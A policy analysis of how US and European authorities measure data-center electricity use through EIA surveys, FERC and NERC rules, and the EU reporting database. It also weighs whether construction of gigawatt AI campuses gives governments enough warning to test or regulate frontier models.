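The United States still has no measured total for the electricity data centers use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates national use with a model based on planned equipment shipments. It projects that data centers will use 11.8 percent of American electricity in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

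EIA tried to collect data from cryptocurrency miners in early 2024 under an emergency procedure. An industry group sued, and EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data, as Utility Dive reported. In March 2026 the agency tried again, more cautiously. It asked each of 196 companies it had identified in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC, to volunteer information on at least one data center (EIA 2026). The questions also cover on-site generation, according to *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*.

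On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the expected number of respondents at 1,400. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year. In April, the agency told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The November notice doesn't specify whether this one is mandatory, and it doesn't list the questions.

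The survey will come too late to warn anyone about a particular campus, because it collects data for the previous year. A campus that opens in January 2027 would first appear in the survey EIA runs in 2028, at least a year after its chips started running. EIA will also publish only totals, though these could still improve forecasts by showing how far off the models behind today's estimates are.

A second source of data will come from the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The Act will require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026) and EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its yearly survey of utilities (商傳媒, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*,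 2026).

Utility sales data leave out electricity that a campus generates for itself. EIA's existing survey of power plants captures only some of it, because the survey has covered only plants that connect to the public grid. In mid-2026 Colossus 2 drew no grid power, so both sources could have missed one of the largest campuses in the world. The new data center survey would cover on-site generation if EIA keeps the pilots' question about it and companies have to answer.

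The same law may also shorten the warning. Blum (2026) reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that it speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and other energy projects and narrows environmental reviews. Kircher and Cha (2026), who oppose the law, argue in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that it will reduce delays for grid connections and for the gas pipelines that supply on-site generators. A project like Jupiter in New Mexico, which stalled largely over a pipeline, might then open sooner and produce fewer public documents. The law should have less effect on local records and company announcements, which provided much of the early evidence at New Carlisle and Abilene.

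### Federal rules on large customers

FERC's new rules are mainly about connecting large customers fairly and keeping the grid stable. According to FERC, the Energy Secretary directed it in October 2025 to consider rules for customers above 20 MW. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC's June 2026 orders to grid operators did not impose uniform national rules.

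The orders cover only six regional grid operators, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. Of the three campuses that have passed 1 GW of facility power, only New Carlisle is in one of their regions. Abilene is on the separate Texas grid, and Colossus 2 is in Memphis, which gets its grid power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility.

Other rules will identify more of the largest customers. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a proposal under which utilities, including those in PJM's region, report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry. In July, FERC also told NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, to file standards for data centers by the end of 2026 (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). NERC has since proposed standards for sites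 that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100,000 volts or more.

A grid operator with detailed power measurements might be able to tell when a campus is training a model, which construction cannot reveal. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, explains that a site's power demand can jump or fall in less than a second during training, while serving users produces steadier demand that follows the time of day. Batteries that smooth the demand would make training harder to detect, and the operator still wouldn't know which company's model was running. Maksimov wants Congress to make data centers report the energy they use for training separately from the energy they use for serving users, which they don't have to do now.

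### European reporting

The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators had to file their first reports by September 15, 2024, and now file by May 15 each year for the previous calendar year. They report figures including installed IT power, total energy use and on-site renewable energy. The Commission keeps each site's data confidential and publishes totals. Operators don't have to disclose how much of their computing goes to training.

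The European threshold is half the proposed American one, but a campus that opened in June 2026 wouldn't have to file until May 2027.

| Collection | Threshold | Timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA data center survey | 1 MW of IT capacity | Proposed for 2027, for the previous year | May be voluntary, totals only |
| Utility sales reports | Not yet clear | After EIA revises its form | On-site power |
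| Registry of large customers | 50 MW | Approved | Campuses without a grid connection |
| NERC reliability standards | 50 MW and 100,000 volts | Awaiting FERC's decision | Says nothing about AI use |
| EU database | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Each May, for the previous year | No warning before a site opens |

### How long governments need

AI laws have taken anywhere from one year to more than four years to get from proposal to application.

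| Measure | Start | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| US executive order on AI, reporting duty | Signed October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 |

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no special rules for general-purpose models such as GPT. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, looks quick partly because the state had already debated an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. California needed 23 months, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 until SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

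President Biden's executive order was faster because it relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. Companies had 90 days to begin reporting any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, including its location and total computing power. That threshold is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, so it would have easily covered Abilene's first building. The order required the information that outsiders now have to infer from cooling fans, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

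Energy regulators can also move quickly when they avoid the usual procedure. FERC issued its June orders eight months after the Energy Secretary's directive. An ordinary rule would probably have taken two to five years, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*.

The warning from real campuses is short compared with these times. The EU needed 51 months, longer than the warning for the first buildings at any of the five campuses compared earlier. California's 12 months would have fitted into Abilene's 14 only if a legislator had introduced the bill within two months of the announcement. At Colossus 2, outsiders had about five months before the first chips started, enough for an executive order but not for either law. Governments get a little longer if their deadline is the first model rather than the first chips, since recent models appeared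 five to nine months after their campuses opened.

The federal energy law took only about three months from introduction to signature, but Congress had argued over versions of it for decades. A government can act quickly on a warning when it has settled most of the details beforehand.

### The case that the warning is long enough

Preparing to test new models takes less time than regulating them. In April 2023, the British government announced a taskforce on frontier AI. Its successor, the AI Safety Institute, published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months later. On the same schedule, a government starting from nothing when Crusoe announced the Abilene data center would have had results about a month before the first building began operating and eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it had trained there.

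Colossus 2 would have left much less time to spare. A thirteen-month period starting with the utility document of May 2025 would have ended in June 2026, a month after xAI released the first model partly trained at the site but before it released Grok 4.5.

Governments can also use construction to estimate how much testing they will need. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, a 1 GW campus could perform 26 times that many operations in a single training run. Each new gigawatt campus therefore makes it easier for developers to train several qualifying models at once. An agency that can test only one or two models at a time has a year or more to hire people and find computing power.

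A government should have an initial team of AI testers whether or not anyone is building a data center campus. Developers already release powerful models several times a year, and some, such as GPT-5, probably didn't need a larger training run than their predecessors. Construction is more useful for deciding how quickly to expand that team.

### The case that it is too short or too vague

Writing rules for a specific campus is harder. Officials must notice the project, decide it is real, agree on what to do and pass a law before the first model appears. If the company uses mobile gas turbines and an existing building, officials may have only about a year.

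Governments also won't know whom or what they are regulating. The developer using a data center can change, as it did at Colossus 1. And governments can't tell from a forecast of computing capacity whether a model will be good at, say, finding security flaws, which matters more to policymakers than the number of chips.

Defenders of the warning can reply that governments can write rules before a campus is built. SB 53 and the EU AI Act set thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training, so they can apply to any developer that crosses them. Governments could write further duties into law now and use construction data to decide when to hire inspectors or change the threshold. They could also require operators to disclose who uses a campus, as well as its capacity. Biden's order shows that companies can start reporting within three months when the legal authority already exists.

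Construction data are more useful for giving governments time to act than for showing them which dangers to expect. Disclosure could identify the developer, but officials would still have to test the model to find out what it can do. They can therefore reasonably use construction data to plan inspections and tests, but the data are a poor basis for rules about particular dangers.

How much evidence a government needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If Uptime Institute is right that companies will use only about a quarter of the power in large proposals, many early warnings will be false. Testers who prepare for a campus that nobody builds can test other models instead. Blocking construction does more harm because it can also delay projects that are almost ready to start, as the Texas pause did.
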